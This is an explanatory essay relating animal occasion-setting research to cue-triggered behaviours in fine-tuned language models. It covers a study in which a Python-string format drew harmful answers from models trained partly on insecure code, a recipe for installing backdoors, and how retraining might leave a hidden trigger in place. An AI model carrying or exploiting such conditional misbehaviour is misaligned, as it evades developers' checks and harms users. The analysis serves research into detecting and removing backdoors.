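# Whether context cues modulate or directly trigger behaviors installed by fine-tuning

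## Conditioning, fine-tuning and the question that joins them

A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on a fairly small set of examples, to change how it answers. Sometimes the resulting behavior appears only when the prompt (the text the model receives) contains some cue, such as a phrase, a format or a topic. Psychologists have studied a similar arrangement in animals for decades. A rat may respond to a tone only after a light. The light could trigger the response directly, or it could change the effect of the tone. Animal experiments can distinguish these two possibilities. Whether the same distinction holds for cues in fine-tuned models is an open question that has received surprisingly little attention.

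*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a good example of such a cue. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of examples. In a fifth of them, an assistant gave insecure code, without a warning, to a user who had asked only for code. The rest were ordinary helpful chat. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers added an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, the models trained on one-fifth insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time. The instruction is harmless in itself, but it resembles the code in the bad examples.

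The Python format may be a *direct trigger*, meaning that training tied the format itself to harmful answers and the question hardly matters. It may instead be a *modulator*, called an *occasion setter* in animal learning. In that case, the question is the *target* linked to harmful answers, and the format changes how strongly that link shows.

The results are consistent with the cue either triggering harmful answers directly or modulating a tendency to give them. None of the training examples paired these questions with harmful answers, so a cue that elicits them looks like a trigger that works on any question. But models fine-tuned on the insecure code alone give harmful answers to unrelated questions without a cue. The questions may therefore have their own link to harmful answers, which the helpful chat suppresses and the format releases.

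The two readings predict different responses to new requests. Suppose someone asks the same model to convert a recipe to metric units, a request with no learned link to harm, and adds the Python instruction. A direct trigger should still push the answer toward harm, whereas a modulator should have no effect because there is no harmful link to modulate. The readings also predict different effects of retraining. A developer might fine-tune the model on thousands of such innocent requests, each with the Python instruction and a good answer. That should weaken a direct trigger, because the format now goes with good answers, but it could leave a modulator intact, because the new examples don't involve the questions that carry the harmful link. The developer would then see clean results and release a model that still misbehaves when one of those questions appears with the Python instruction. These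 predictions come from animal research by analogy, and Dubiński and colleagues did not set out to test them.

### The vocabulary of conditioning

The standard example is Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, which *Learning in Associative Networks through Pavlovian Dynamics* (2024) also uses for its mathematical model. A dog salivates at food without any training, so food is an *unconditioned stimulus*. The experimenter repeatedly sounds a bell before giving the dog food, until the bell alone makes it salivate. The bell is now a *conditioned stimulus*, and the salivation it produces is a *conditioned response*. A trial that ends in food is a *reinforced trial*.

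A stimulus can also come to signal that no food will follow. If food follows a tone except when a light accompanies the tone, the light may suppress the response to the tone. Psychologists call it *excitation* when a stimulus activates a representation of the outcome, and *inhibition* when it counteracts that activation. In *extinction*, the experimenter repeatedly presents the bell without the food and the response fades, but it can return when the surroundings change.

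Links between a stimulus and an outcome are only one of the possible solutions to a task that Fraser and Holland (2019) describe in *Occasion Setting*. A rat gets food after a target stimulus when a second stimulus, the feature, accompanies it, and gets nothing when the target comes alone. The rat could associate the feature with the food, or treat feature and target together as one new stimulus, a *compound cue*. It could also associate the target with the food and learn that the feature signals when the target will be followed by food. The feature is an occasion setter only in the last case. The rat's overall success at the task looks much the same in all three.

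The word "occasion" goes back to B. F. Skinner, who studied *operant* behavior, meaning behavior shaped by its consequences. A rat learns to press a lever because pressing brings food. If pressing brings food only while a lamp is on, the rat comes to press mostly when the lamp is on. Skinner called the lamp a discriminative stimulus. In a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 1*, he insisted that such a stimulus does not "elicit" the response in the sense of making it happen. The lamp is only part of the occasion on which the animal responds and gets its reward. The lamp does come before the lever press, just as a stimulus comes before a reflex, but the Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 7* warns against putting both under one stimulus-response formula.

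Fraser and Holland count Skinner's 1938 work among the sources of modern research on occasion setting. Skinner distinguished two kinds of control, and a way to test for that distinction in Pavlovian learning came decades later.

### Fine-tuning, system prompts and backdoors

A language model's behavior depends on its *weights*, which are billions of numbers. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them on examples, each with a prompt x and a wanted answer y. The training program computes the probability the model assigns to each piece of the answer, then combines these probabilities into the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The loss is large when the model assigns the wanted answer a low probability. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples.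 In another method, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those with higher reward scores more likely. Harvard's explainer on the method traces it to Skinner's operant conditioning.

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the conversation, usually to set the model's role or the form of its answers. Markers separate it from the user's request, but the model processes both as a single sequence. It works well as a cue because it can stay the same while the requests vary. It can also become a cue unintentionally. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that fine-tuning with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent, an effect they call *conditionalization*.

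A *backdoor* is a behavior that someone deliberately trains a model to show only when a chosen cue is in the input. The eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) are harmless. Each is cued by three random words, and the effects include answering in French or writing everything in capitals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes in more detail how to train a backdoor into the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary instructions with ordinary answers make up 90% of the training data. The other 10% is split about evenly between examples that pair the cue with the unusual behavior and near misses, which resemble the cue but have normal answers. Several thousand examples and a few hundred weight updates are enough to install the backdoor.

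Most of this recipe is familiar from animal research. Responding is rewarded only when the feature is present, which is *feature-positive training*, and the near misses sharpen the feature's boundary. The important difference is that a model can answer in French whatever the user asks. If the cue always calls for French, training doesn't require the model to learn anything about particular requests, and a direct trigger would be enough.

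### The mapping and its limits

The correspondence between the two fields looks like this:

| Conditioning | Fine-tuned model | The Python-string case |
|---|---|---|
| Cue (the light) | System prompt, tag, format or topic | The instruction to answer as a Python string |
| Target (the tone) | A kind of user request | A question such as how to make a quick buck |
| Response | A behavior in the model's output | A harmful answer |
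| Reinforcement | Training examples whose answers show the behavior | The insecure-code examples |
| No reinforcement | Training examples with ordinary answers | The helpful chat |

The right-hand column is already an imperfect fit. The insecure-code examples contained coding requests and bad code, while the test used everyday questions and looked for harmful answers of any sort. Both the target and the response therefore changed between training and test, whereas the basic animal experiment uses the same tone in both.

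Reinforcement is hard to map onto fine-tuning for a different reason. In Pavlov's experiments, the food was the outcome and the dog's salivation was a separate response. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answer is both the outcome that follows the request and the response that training makes more likely. Fraser and Holland define an occasion setter as something that acts on the link between a target and an outcome. A fine-tuned model has no obvious counterpart to the food, so a modulator in a model would have to act on the direct link from request to answer.

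Each time a researcher tests a rat without food, the test itself slightly extinguishes the response. An ordinary test doesn't change a deployed model in this way, because its weights usually stay fixed. A researcher can give it ten thousand prompts and start afresh with each one, which makes clean tests easier. But showing the model the cue also has no lasting effect, so a developer who wants to extinguish a response has to train the model again. Every new training example must contain some answer, so there is no equivalent of presenting the bell without food. The nearest animal procedure is often counterconditioning, in which the experimenter pairs the old stimulus with a different outcome.

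Timing is even harder to translate. Fraser and Holland report that longer intervals and empty gaps between stimuli favor occasion setting in animals, while presenting the stimuli together favors simple links. A prompt has an order but no duration, and all of it is available when the model begins its answer. In most current models, each position in the text draws only on earlier positions, so a cue can shape how the model processes the request only if it comes before the request. Order may well matter for that reason. Still, it would be a stretch to equate a system prompt followed by a question with a light followed by a tone.

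Conditioning and fine-tuning involve similar learning processes. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the best-known theory of conditioning, learning on each trial is proportional to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome predicted by all the stimuli present together. Qiao (2025) recalls in *Attention as Conditioning* that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto noted in 1981 that this is an error-correcting rule engineers already knew. It amounts to gradient descent for a very simple predictor. But the Rescorla–Wagner model represents what an animal has learned as one number for each stimulus, whereas a language model spreads what it learns over weights that serve all its other behaviors as well, so training it on examples of bad code can change its advice about money.

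Experimenters choose a light or a tone partly because it means little to the rat. A pretrained model, however, already has many associations with "Answer as a Python string" and can already write harmful advice, so fine-tuning may have linked two things that were already there. Three random words are closer to a neutral stimulus. For any other cue, testing it on the original model would help show whether its effect comes from the fine-tuning.

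### Earlier uses of conditioning theory

Researchers have compared language models to conditioned animals several times, mostly to explain what happens inside a single prompt. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mixed accurate and inappropriate passages in the material a model consults before answering. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate ones cut the quality of GPT-4o's responses by 23%. The paper explains such results with an adapted Rescorla–Wagner model, in which a passage's "associative strength" is its share of influence over the output. The adaptation is loose, because these shares always add up to the maximum the theory allows, and under the original rule no further learning could then take place. Wang and colleagues have to discount the competing passages for the strengths to change. The resulting model is a rule of diminishing returns,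 which many other theories would also predict.

Several of the same researchers made the broader case in a position paper, *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They describe a "contextual reflex" and acknowledge that it arises almost instantly and without any change in the weights. In both papers, the passages are cues that compete for influence, and neither paper treats one passage as a switch for the effect of another.

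*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the animal procedure. Its conditioning tasks give a model four turns in which, for example, a certain kind of file keeps causing failures. After two turns of unrelated talk, the file type comes up again, and the benchmark scores only the model's first action. None of the 17 models tested scored above 66% on the whole benchmark, which also covers two other kinds of memory. But all the learning takes place within the conversation and does not change the model's weights.

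Qiao's paper is the most exact of these comparisons. It proves that the update rule in one type of attention layer, DeltaNet, matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term. In an experiment, small networks learned an association alongside one context token, then had it extinguished alongside another. When the first context returned, networks with standard attention recovered the response by 38.8% to 43.8% more than the sum of the separate effects of cue and context. Such an excess would suggest that a context does more than add an association of its own. However, the networks had only one or two layers, and Qiao's theory covers only associations formed within the input, not the slow training of the weights. The paper's glossary includes extinction and renewal but not occasion setting.

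The task in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) is closer in design to occasion setting. A model sees made-up words and must answer left or right to each. Two contexts alternate, and the correct answer to every word flips when the context changes. But the context is hidden and the model has to infer it from the outcomes, so there is no visible cue to present alone or combine with a new word.

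The comparisons for fine-tuning are fewer and more practical. In the essay *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a neuroscientist with twenty years' experience of training rats and mice advises AI developers. A dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, because nothing in the lessons showed which part of the scene mattered. To prevent this, the trainer varies everything irrelevant during training. If a response spreads too widely, the trainer mixes in closely related cues that should not produce it, which serve much the same purpose as the near misses in the backdoor recipe. The advice is about how far a behavior spreads, and it applies equally to triggers and modulators.

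No study of language models appears to use occasion setting by name. Leising, Nerz and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Studying Occasion Setting?*, observe that psychologists have also largely kept the idea within traditional associative-learning experiments, and they suggest looking for it in spatial learning and theory of mind. In a commentary on their review, *Occasion Setting, Disjunctive Problem Structures, and the Art of Rationalizing Mistakes*, Schlegelmilch finds it wherever a learned relation between two variables depends on a third. Nearly every backdoor would fit that description, including direct triggers. Leising and colleagues' definition is narrower and more useful for fine-tuned models, because it requires the cue's effect on the target to be independent of any direct control the cue has over behavior. Establishing that independence requires at least testing the cue with another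 target, as well as comparing the model's answers with and without the cue.

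## Three ways a cue can control a response

Feature-positive training shows why comparing behavior with and without a cue reveals little about how the cue controls the response. In this training, a rat gets food after a light (the cue, F) paired with a tone (the target, T), but not after the tone alone. Psychologists write this as FT+, T−. Any account of what the rat has learned must predict a full response (1) to FT and no response (0) to T, and the direct-trigger, modulator and compound-cue accounts all do.

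### The direct trigger

Written out, the Rescorla–Wagner rule changes the associative strength V of every stimulus present on a trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

As Pearce and Bouton explain in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (2001), λ is the strength that the outcome supports. Here it is 1 on trials with food and 0 on trials without. ΣV is the total strength of all the stimuli present, which is the animal's prediction, so the bracketed term is the prediction error. α and β set the speed of learning. α depends on how noticeable the stimulus is, and β depends on the outcome.

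Suppose αβ is 0.5 and both strengths start at zero. On the first trial, the light and tone appear together, followed by food. The error is 1, so both strengths rise to 0.5. Next, the tone appears alone without food. The prediction is 0.5, so the tone's strength drops to 0.25. On the next joint trial, the prediction is 0.75 and the error is 0.25, which raises the light to 0.625 and the tone to 0.375. Another trial with the tone alone lowers the tone to about 0.19. The tone loses strength each time it appears without food, which never happens to the light.

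Learning stops when every error is zero. That requires V_F + V_T = 1 on joint trials and V_T = 0 on trials with the tone alone. The light therefore ends at 1 and the tone at 0, which means the light has become a direct trigger. *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations* (Ghirlanda, 2018) gives a general method for calculating such end states without simulating trials.

### The modulator

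For a modulator, the tone's link to food works only when the light is on:

response = g(F) × V_T

Here V_T is 1, and the gate g(F) is 1 with the light and 0 without it. The product is 1 for FT and 0 for T, as required. The light has no link of its own to the food.

This equation is a much less complete theory than the Rescorla–Wagner rule because it doesn't explain how the rat acquires the gate. Psychologists call such accounts *hierarchical* because one stimulus controls the link between two other events. Fraser and Holland favor a hierarchical account but concede that nobody has developed one formally except as part of a network model.

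Some evidence suggests that animals also learn gates by error correction. In *Can existing associative principles explain occasion setting?*, Bonardi, Robinson and Jennings describe a 1991 experiment in which rats first learned that one cue signaled when a target would bring food. The experimenter then added a second cue alongside it. The added cue gained less control over that target than over another target, for which the rats had no established signal. This is *blocking*, which the Rescorla–Wagner model explains for ordinary stimuli. If something present already predicts the outcome, there is little error left to learn from. But compound cues could also explain the result, so it doesn't show that a gate exists.

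### The compound cue

John Pearce's configural theory drops the assumption that a pair of stimuli is the sum of its parts. The rat treats light-and-tone as one pattern, with a single link of strength E to the food. The tone alone is a different pattern with its own link. What the rat learns about one pattern carries over to another in proportion to their similarity,

S = N_C² / (N₁ × N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of elements in the two patterns and N_C is the number they share. FT has two elements and T has one, which they share, so their similarity is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. F and T share nothing, so theirs is 0. The response to a pattern is its own strength plus whatever carries over from the others.

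At the end of training, then:

- For FT: E_FT + 0.5 × E_T = 1
- For T: E_T + 0.5 × E_FT = 0

The equation for T gives E_T = −0.5 × E_FT. Substituting this into the equation for FT gives 0.75 × E_FT = 1, so E_FT is 1.33 and E_T is −0.67. These values satisfy both equations, since FT yields 1.33 − 0.33 = 1 and T yields −0.67 + 0.67 = 0. E_FT must exceed 1 because the tone's inhibition carries over to the pair.

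In *Asymptotic Predictions of the Pearce-Model for Negative Patterning*, Melchers applies the same method to another task and gets the same two values, on a scale where the full response is 100. In that task, food follows the pairs AB and CD but not BC or DA. Each rewarded pair shares one element with both unrewarded pairs. The results match because the two similarities of 0.25 add up to the same 0.5.

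### Two probes that separate them

Three explanations now fit the training perfectly. The experimenter can test them with two probes, each starting from the end of the original training. In cue extinction, the experimenter presents the light alone, without food, until any response to it is gone, then tests the light and tone together. In a transfer test, the experimenter presents the light with a stimulus X that has separately acquired a strength of 1.

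| Test | Direct trigger | Modulator | Compound cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F with T, end of training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T alone, end of training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F alone, before extinction | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| F with T, after extinction of F | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| F with X | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |

If the light is a trigger, its value adds to that of the cue it is paired with. Extinction lowers the light's value from 1 to 0, and the tone's value was already 0, so together they give 0. Before extinction, presenting the light with X adds the light's 1 to X's 1, giving 2.

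A modulator does not predict food by itself, so presenting the light without food produces no error and does not change the gate. The light and tone together still give 1 × 1 = 1. The gate acts on the tone's link, so X keeps its own strength of 1.

For the compound cue, the light alone gets half of the pair's strength before extinction, 0.5 × 1.33 = 0.67. To bring that response to zero, the light must acquire a strength of its own of −0.67. Half of this carries over to the pair, along with half of the tone's −0.67, so the response to FT becomes 1.33 − 0.33 − 0.33 = 0.67. In the transfer test, the new pair FX shares one of its two elements with FT, so their similarity is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Its similarity to X is 0.5, so the response is 0.25 × 1.33 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.83.

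That last figure is lower than the response to X alone because, in Pearce's theory, any added stimulus makes X less like the X of training. A light that the rat had never seen would reduce the response to 0.5, so the response is 0.33 higher with the trained light than with a new one. A transfer test therefore needs a new cue as a control, since without one the trained light could seem slightly inhibitory.

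Using both probes also helps when a cue is partly a trigger and partly a modulator. Suppose the light has a direct strength of 0.33 and opens a gate on a tone of strength 0.67. The total is 1, so the cue passes the training test. After extinction of the light, the pair gives 0.67, the same as a compound cue. With X, however, the mixed cue gives 1.33 and the compound gives 0.83.

The exact values for the compound cue depend on treating the light and tone as equally noticeable. If the tone instead counts as three elements, the light as one, and X as three, the same equations give 0.86 after extinction and 0.89 with X. A compound that the target dominates is therefore hard to tell from a modulator. The pattern across the probes is more informative than any single number.

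Animal experiments have produced results close to the trigger column, mostly when the cue accompanies the target, and results close to the modulator column, mostly when the cue precedes it. For a language model, the sums need a scale with no upper limit, such as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because a probability cannot reach 2.

### Where a modulator might act

The gate equation does not specify what the gate acts on. In a simple picture of conditioning, the tone activates the rat's representation of the tone, a link carries that activation to a representation of food, and the response follows. A light could act on any of these steps.

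The light might act on the representation of the target, here the tone, for instance by drawing attention to it. The light should then strengthen every response to the tone, whatever outcome the tone predicts. If the experimenter later paired the tone with a different outcome, the light should affect the new response too.

Robert Rescorla proposed in 1985 that a modulator acts on the outcome instead. In his account, the light lowers the threshold at which other stimuli can activate the representation of food. The light should therefore help any stimulus linked to food, including one that has never appeared with the light.

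Peter Holland, borrowing a model from William Estes, proposed that a *control element* links the representations of tone and food, and that the light acts on this element. The light should then lose its influence when either the target (the tone) or the outcome (the food) changes.

Changing the target and the outcome separately can distinguish the proposals. Holland's early tests of both changes, as Fraser and Holland recount them, supported the control-element proposal. But cues often influence a new target to some degree, especially one that has been the target of another occasion setter. Pearce and Bouton point out that the control-element proposal does not predict this without modification.

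Bonardi and colleagues reply that ordinary generalization may account for the transfer. The two tones share some features, so training that links one tone to food also partly links the other to food. A light that acts on the shared part of the link would affect responses to both tones. This explanation makes the link account consistent with the transfer but also harder to refute, since almost any amount of transfer could reflect some shared feature.

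Another proposal, from Mark Bouton and James Nelson, is that the light may simply suppress the tone's inhibitory link. The tone acquires both an excitatory and an inhibitory link during feature-positive training because it sometimes comes with food and sometimes without. The proposal would explain why occasion setters sometimes influence a stimulus that has been conditioned and then extinguished, since such a stimulus also has both links. Bonardi and colleagues object that some experiments have found occasion setting for targets with no inhibitory strength.

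These proposals affect how to read the transfer row of the table, because the value of 1 for a modulator is based on the assumption that the gate acts on the tone or on its link to food. A light that lowered the threshold for food could also raise the response to X, and it would look like a trigger on that probe alone. Extinction of the light would still distinguish it from a trigger.

The same ambiguity could arise in a fine-tuned model. If the Python-string instruction from the GPT-4o experiment brought out harmful answers to many kinds of question, it might be triggering them directly, or it might be lowering the threshold for harmful answers in general. A lower threshold would affect every request that already has some tendency to produce a harmful answer. Only a request with no such tendency, like the recipe conversion, would distinguish these two explanations.

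### What an additive learner cannot learn

Feature-positive training has an additive solution, in which the light has a weight of 1 and the tone has a weight of 0, so success on it can't show that a learner does more than add. Testing for that requires a task that adding can't solve, such as *negative patterning*, in which food follows the light alone and the tone alone, but not the two together (A+, B+, AB−).

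An additive learner needs V_A = 1 and V_B = 1 to respond correctly to each stimulus alone, but its response to the pair is then 2 when it should be 0. More training can't fix this. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, the Rescorla–Wagner rule increases each stimulus's V in proportion to 1 − V on its own trials and decreases it in proportion to 2V on joint trials. These changes balance when V is one third. The response to the pair is then two thirds, twice the response to either stimulus alone, although the task requires a weaker response to the pair and animals can learn it.

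A second task that an additive learner cannot solve is closer to occasion setting. *US specificity of occasion setting* (Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings, 2012) describes training in which cue A signals that food will follow target x but not target y, while cue B signals the reverse. ("US" stands for unconditioned stimulus.) The rewarded pairs are Ax and By, and the unrewarded pairs are Ay and Bx. The strengths of the two rewarded pairs add up to A + B + x + y, and so do those of the two unrewarded pairs. An additive learner would need this total to be 2 for the rewarded pairs and 0 for the unrewarded pairs.

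Any solution needs a term that depends on both stimuli at once. Wagner and Rescorla supposed that the pair creates an additional cue that neither stimulus produces alone, as *SSCC TD* (Mondragón, Gray and colleagues, 2014) explains. In negative patterning, this *configural cue* becomes inhibitory, and a strength of −2 cancels the combined strength of the two stimuli (1 + 1 − 2 = 0).

Pearce's theory needs no extra cue, because the pair has its own link. Melchers calculates strengths of 200 for each single stimulus and −200 for the pair, or 2 and −2 on the scale used here. The total is then 2 − 1 = 1 for each single stimulus and −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 for the pair. Gates would also produce this pattern if each stimulus closed the gate on the other's link to food.

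The limit applies to plain addition, and some theories that break stimuli into elements avoid it. Harris proposed an elemental model that explains both negative patterning and tasks like the one with two cues and two targets. *The representation of stimulus conjunction in theories of associative learning* describes another model of this general kind, which adds elements that depend on which other stimuli are present. Its simulations cover tasks whose conflicting results had been used as evidence for both sides. Solving a patterning problem therefore rules out simple triggers but doesn't show which other mechanism controls the response.

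A neural network can learn such tasks if it has *hidden units*, which sit between the inputs and the output. For example, a hidden unit H might receive 1 from A and 1 from B, and switch on only if its total input exceeds 1.5, so that it responds only to the pair. An output of A + B − 2H is then 1 for either stimulus alone and 0 for both together. Without the threshold, H would equal A + B, and the output would again be a weighted sum of the two inputs. Training can find useful weights for the hidden units, so nobody has to specify the right combination in advance.

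In 1998, Nestor Schmajuk, Jeffrey Lamoureux and Peter Holland built a network of this kind to model occasion setting. Every stimulus has a direct path to the output and an indirect path through five hidden units. A stimulus can therefore act as a trigger through the direct path and as an occasion setter through the indirect one, and the two roles can be independent. The hidden units start with quite different connection weights, so they can learn different functions.

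Fraser and Holland report how the network solved feature-positive training when the light precedes the tone. The tone excites the output directly, but it also excites hidden units that inhibit the output. The light inhibits those hidden units, which allows the tone to produce the response. No hidden unit learns the more obvious solution of exciting the output when it detects light and tone together.

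Suppose the tone sends 1 to both the output and a hidden unit, the hidden unit sends −1 to the output, and the light sends −1 to the hidden unit, whose activity cannot fall below zero. The tone alone gives 1 − 1 = 0. Adding the light silences the hidden unit, so the output is 1. The light alone gives 0, so presenting it without food creates no error and changes no weights. A stimulus X with only a direct link to the output gives 1 with or without the light. These match all the modulator's results in the table.

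Suppose that X has been through conditioning and extinction, and has acquired a connection to the same hidden unit. The network then outputs 0 for X alone and 1 for X with the light. It therefore explains why an occasion setter might affect some new targets and not others, because transfer depends on whether the target has this inhibitory path. Bouton and Nelson had reached much the same idea without a network.

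A language model has many layers of hidden units and can represent a trigger, a gate or a compound, so knowing its architecture isn't enough to tell which one fine-tuning has produced. The training data can rule out an additive solution if one kind of request gets the behavior under the first cue and only the other kind gets it under the second.

### Is modulation only compound learning?

In the gate equation, the light and the tone are each either present (1) or absent (0), so g(F) × V_T reduces to F × T. A compound cue that has a strength of 1 and shares nothing with its parts gives the same product. It also matches the modulator in every row of the table, because extinguishing responses to the light alone does not change the compound's strength, and presenting X with the light does not activate the compound. Ordinary learning about a compound could therefore explain these results without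 a special process for controlling links.

Many psychologists found this persuasive. Bonardi and colleagues disagree, but they write that independent evidence for compound cues accumulated and that the simpler theory became more prominent than the alternatives.

However, Wagner and Rescorla's version of this simpler account matches a modulator's results only if the configural cue is far more noticeable than the light itself. In their version, the light, the tone and the configural cue compete for strength. The light and the configural cue are present on exactly the same trials, so if they are equally noticeable, they end at 0.5 each. Extinguishing the light then cuts the response to the pair to 0.5, and presenting the light with X gives 1.5. A modulator would give 1 in both tests, and the configural cue must gain nearly all the strength to produce those values.

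The similarity of cue and target bears on whether occasion setting is a form of compound learning. Two stimuli presumably merge into a single pattern, or configural cue, more easily when they are alike and occur together, but occasion setting tends to appear under the opposite conditions. Holland compared tasks in which cue and target belonged to the same sense with tasks in which one was a sight and the other a sound. Rats learned more easily with the same sense when cue and target came together, but with different senses when the cue came first, which favors occasion setting. If occasion setting were compound learning, the configural cue would have to be strongest where the two stimuli have least in common.

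Pearce's theory avoids part of this objection because it holds that animals treat every combination as a pattern, so none is easier to form than another. Timing and similarity matter because they affect how much carries over between patterns. If the light goes off before the tone starts, only a fading trace of the light remains when the food arrives. The pattern is then mostly tone, much as in the three-to-one example above, and the light behaves almost like a modulator.

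The results on similarity fit his model less well. Suppose two lights share an element, but a light and a tone do not. The pair of lights then has three elements and the target light has two, both of which belong to the pair, so the similarity between pair and target rises from 0.5 to 4/(3 × 2) = 0.67. That should make the discrimination harder whatever the timing. It seems harder when the cue comes first, but Holland found the reverse when the stimuli came together.

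A related theory by Allan Wagner and Susan Brandon may do better. In their *replaced-elements* account, the tone changes part of how the animal represents the light. Some elements of the light are active with or without the tone, while others are active only alongside it. Most of the learning can involve the latter, which are unaffected by extinguishing the light alone. Fraser and Holland acknowledge that a computational version from 2017 predicted most of the effects of timing and similarity. The argument from similarity is therefore strong against a simple configural cue, but it doesn't rule out every theory of compound learning.

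Bonardi and colleagues (2012) instead varied the kind of food. A standard compound cue contains the light and the tone but no information about what follows them, whereas a modulator that acts on the link between a cue and its outcome should be sensitive to that outcome. In their experiments, one light signaled that a sound would bring sucrose, and another light signaled that a different sound would bring oil. They then tested the lights with two new sounds, one paired separately with sucrose and the other with oil. The rats responded more when the light and the new sound had signaled the same food.

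That favors a modulator, but the effect was fragile. In the first two tests, the 16 rats responded at almost the same rate whether or not the foods matched. The difference appeared only in a third test, which left out the ordinary training trials. A later study with lights that signaled the absence of food also found an effect of matching foods, but only in the second half of testing.

Robert Honey and Andrew Watt had proposed a version of compound learning that can explain the matching effect. In their network, the cue (the light), the target (the sound) and the food all connect to the same hidden unit. A new sound that predicts the same food also connects to that unit, so the light and the new sound both activate it. If the cue and the target play the same role in this way, replacing either should have a similar effect. Bonardi and colleagues therefore kept the original sounds and replaced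 the lights with others that had predicted sucrose or oil on their own. Whether the foods matched now made no difference. One would expect this asymmetry if the light controls the link between the sound and the food.

Timing is also hard to explain with compounds. In an experiment that Bonardi and colleagues describe in their review, the cue signaled to rats whether food would come 6 or 30 seconds after the start of a target. The researchers then lengthened the gap between cue and target from 5 to 29 seconds. The rats still responded at the right times, although the trace of the cue, and therefore any compound of trace and target, must have been quite different by then.

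Bonardi and colleagues conclude that animals learn about compounds and also use some form of hierarchical control. Their version of hierarchical control gives each link a hidden unit that can open or close it. The compound and hierarchical accounts therefore both now rely on hidden units and on extra assumptions about how they work. Fraser and Holland are more cautious, and warn that passing two or three tests does not guarantee a modulatory process.

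For someone trying to remove a behavior from a fine-tuned model, this dispute may matter less than whether the cue triggers the behavior directly. By analogy with the extinction row of the table, an evenly balanced compound would keep two thirds of its effect after a developer retrained the model on the cue with innocent requests, so it could mislead the developer much as a modulator would.

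## Animal tests that tell a modulator from a trigger

When a light regularly comes before food, a rat rears on its hind legs as the light comes on, then stands quietly with its head in the food cup. When a tone comes before food, the rat startles and makes short, rapid jerks of the head, usually near the cup. Fraser and Holland recount that Robert Ross and Peter Holland used this difference in 1981 to find out which stimulus a rat is responding to when food follows the combination of a light and a tone. In two other tests, psychologists weaken or reverse the cue's own link to food, or try the cue on new targets.

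### The form of the response

Ross and Holland gave rats feature-positive training with a light as the cue and a tone as the target. In simultaneous training, the two came on together, and the light became a direct trigger. The rats reared and put their heads in the cup during the pair and during the light alone, but did nothing during the tone alone. When the tone was the cue and the light was the target, the rats jerked their heads during the pair and during the tone alone.

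In serial training, the tone followed the light. The rats still reared to the light, so the light had some link of its own to food. They now also jerked their heads during the tone, but only when the light had come before it. A light that predicts food doesn't make rats jerk their heads, so this response had to come from a link between the tone and food. The light determined whether that link showed in the rats' behavior. With the roles exchanged, the rats reared to the light only when the tone had come first.

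Holland (1986) compared simultaneous and serial training in *Temporal determinants of occasion setting in feature-positive discriminations*. He divided 32 rats into four groups, and on rewarded trials food always came 15 seconds after the light went on. In the simultaneous group, the light and tone both lasted the full 15 seconds. In the most clearly serial group, a 5-second light was followed by a 5-second gap and then a 5-second tone. Observers scored one behavior every 1.25 seconds from videotape. Over the first 15 sessions, head jerks made up a median of 32% of behavior during the tone on rewarded trials in that serial group, but only 3% in the simultaneous group. The simultaneous group also learned the task. By the end of training, these rats reared in 37% of observations when the light and tone came together and in 4% when the tone came alone.

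Holland tested whether the light and the tone each made the rats slightly inclined to jerk their heads, with only the two together being enough to produce a response. He used a clicker that he had paired with food only a few times. If the light contributed some head jerking of its own, it should have strengthened the weak response to the clicker. Instead, it reduced that response in every rat in one serial group and in half the rats in the other. When the light came on and no tone followed, the rats jerked their heads for no more than 1% of the period when the tone was due.

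A second experiment, with 80 rats, varied the timing of the light and the tone. The groups differed considerably in how much they jerked their heads during the tone, but not reliably in how much they reared to the light alone or in how well the light substituted for food when it followed a new sound. Changing the timing therefore altered the light's strength as a modulator without detectably changing its strength as a trigger.

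Pigeons allow a simpler test because they peck at a small lighted key that predicts food, but don't peck when a diffuse light or sound predicts it. Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that a diffuse cue could still bring out pecking at a key if the key led to food only when that cue was present. The cue's own link to food could not have produced the pecks.

The test works only if the two stimuli reliably produce different responses, which is not guaranteed even with rats, lights and tones. In one experiment in *Transfer of facilitation in the rat* (Davidson and Rescorla, 1986), rats jerked their heads to visual targets in 58% of observations on rewarded trials, nearly as often as to auditory ones (69%). They reared to the visual targets slightly less on rewarded trials (21%) than when the target came alone (25%). Davidson and Rescorla suspect that rearing to a light sometimes reflects attention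 to it rather than an expectation of food.

### Weakening or reversing the cue's own link

In experiments published in 1989, Holland trained rats and then repeatedly presented the cue without food. When the cue and target had been presented simultaneously in training, this substantially weakened the response to the two together. After serial training, in which the cue came before the target, the rats reared less to the light cue but jerked their heads to the target tone as much as before. Fraser and Holland report the same contrast in fear conditioning and in a task in which rats pressed a lever for food. Rescorla also found that a cue still controlled pigeons' responses after extinction, and other researchers found the same in a task with spatial landmarks.

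The cue therefore behaved much like a trigger after simultaneous training and like a modulator after serial training.

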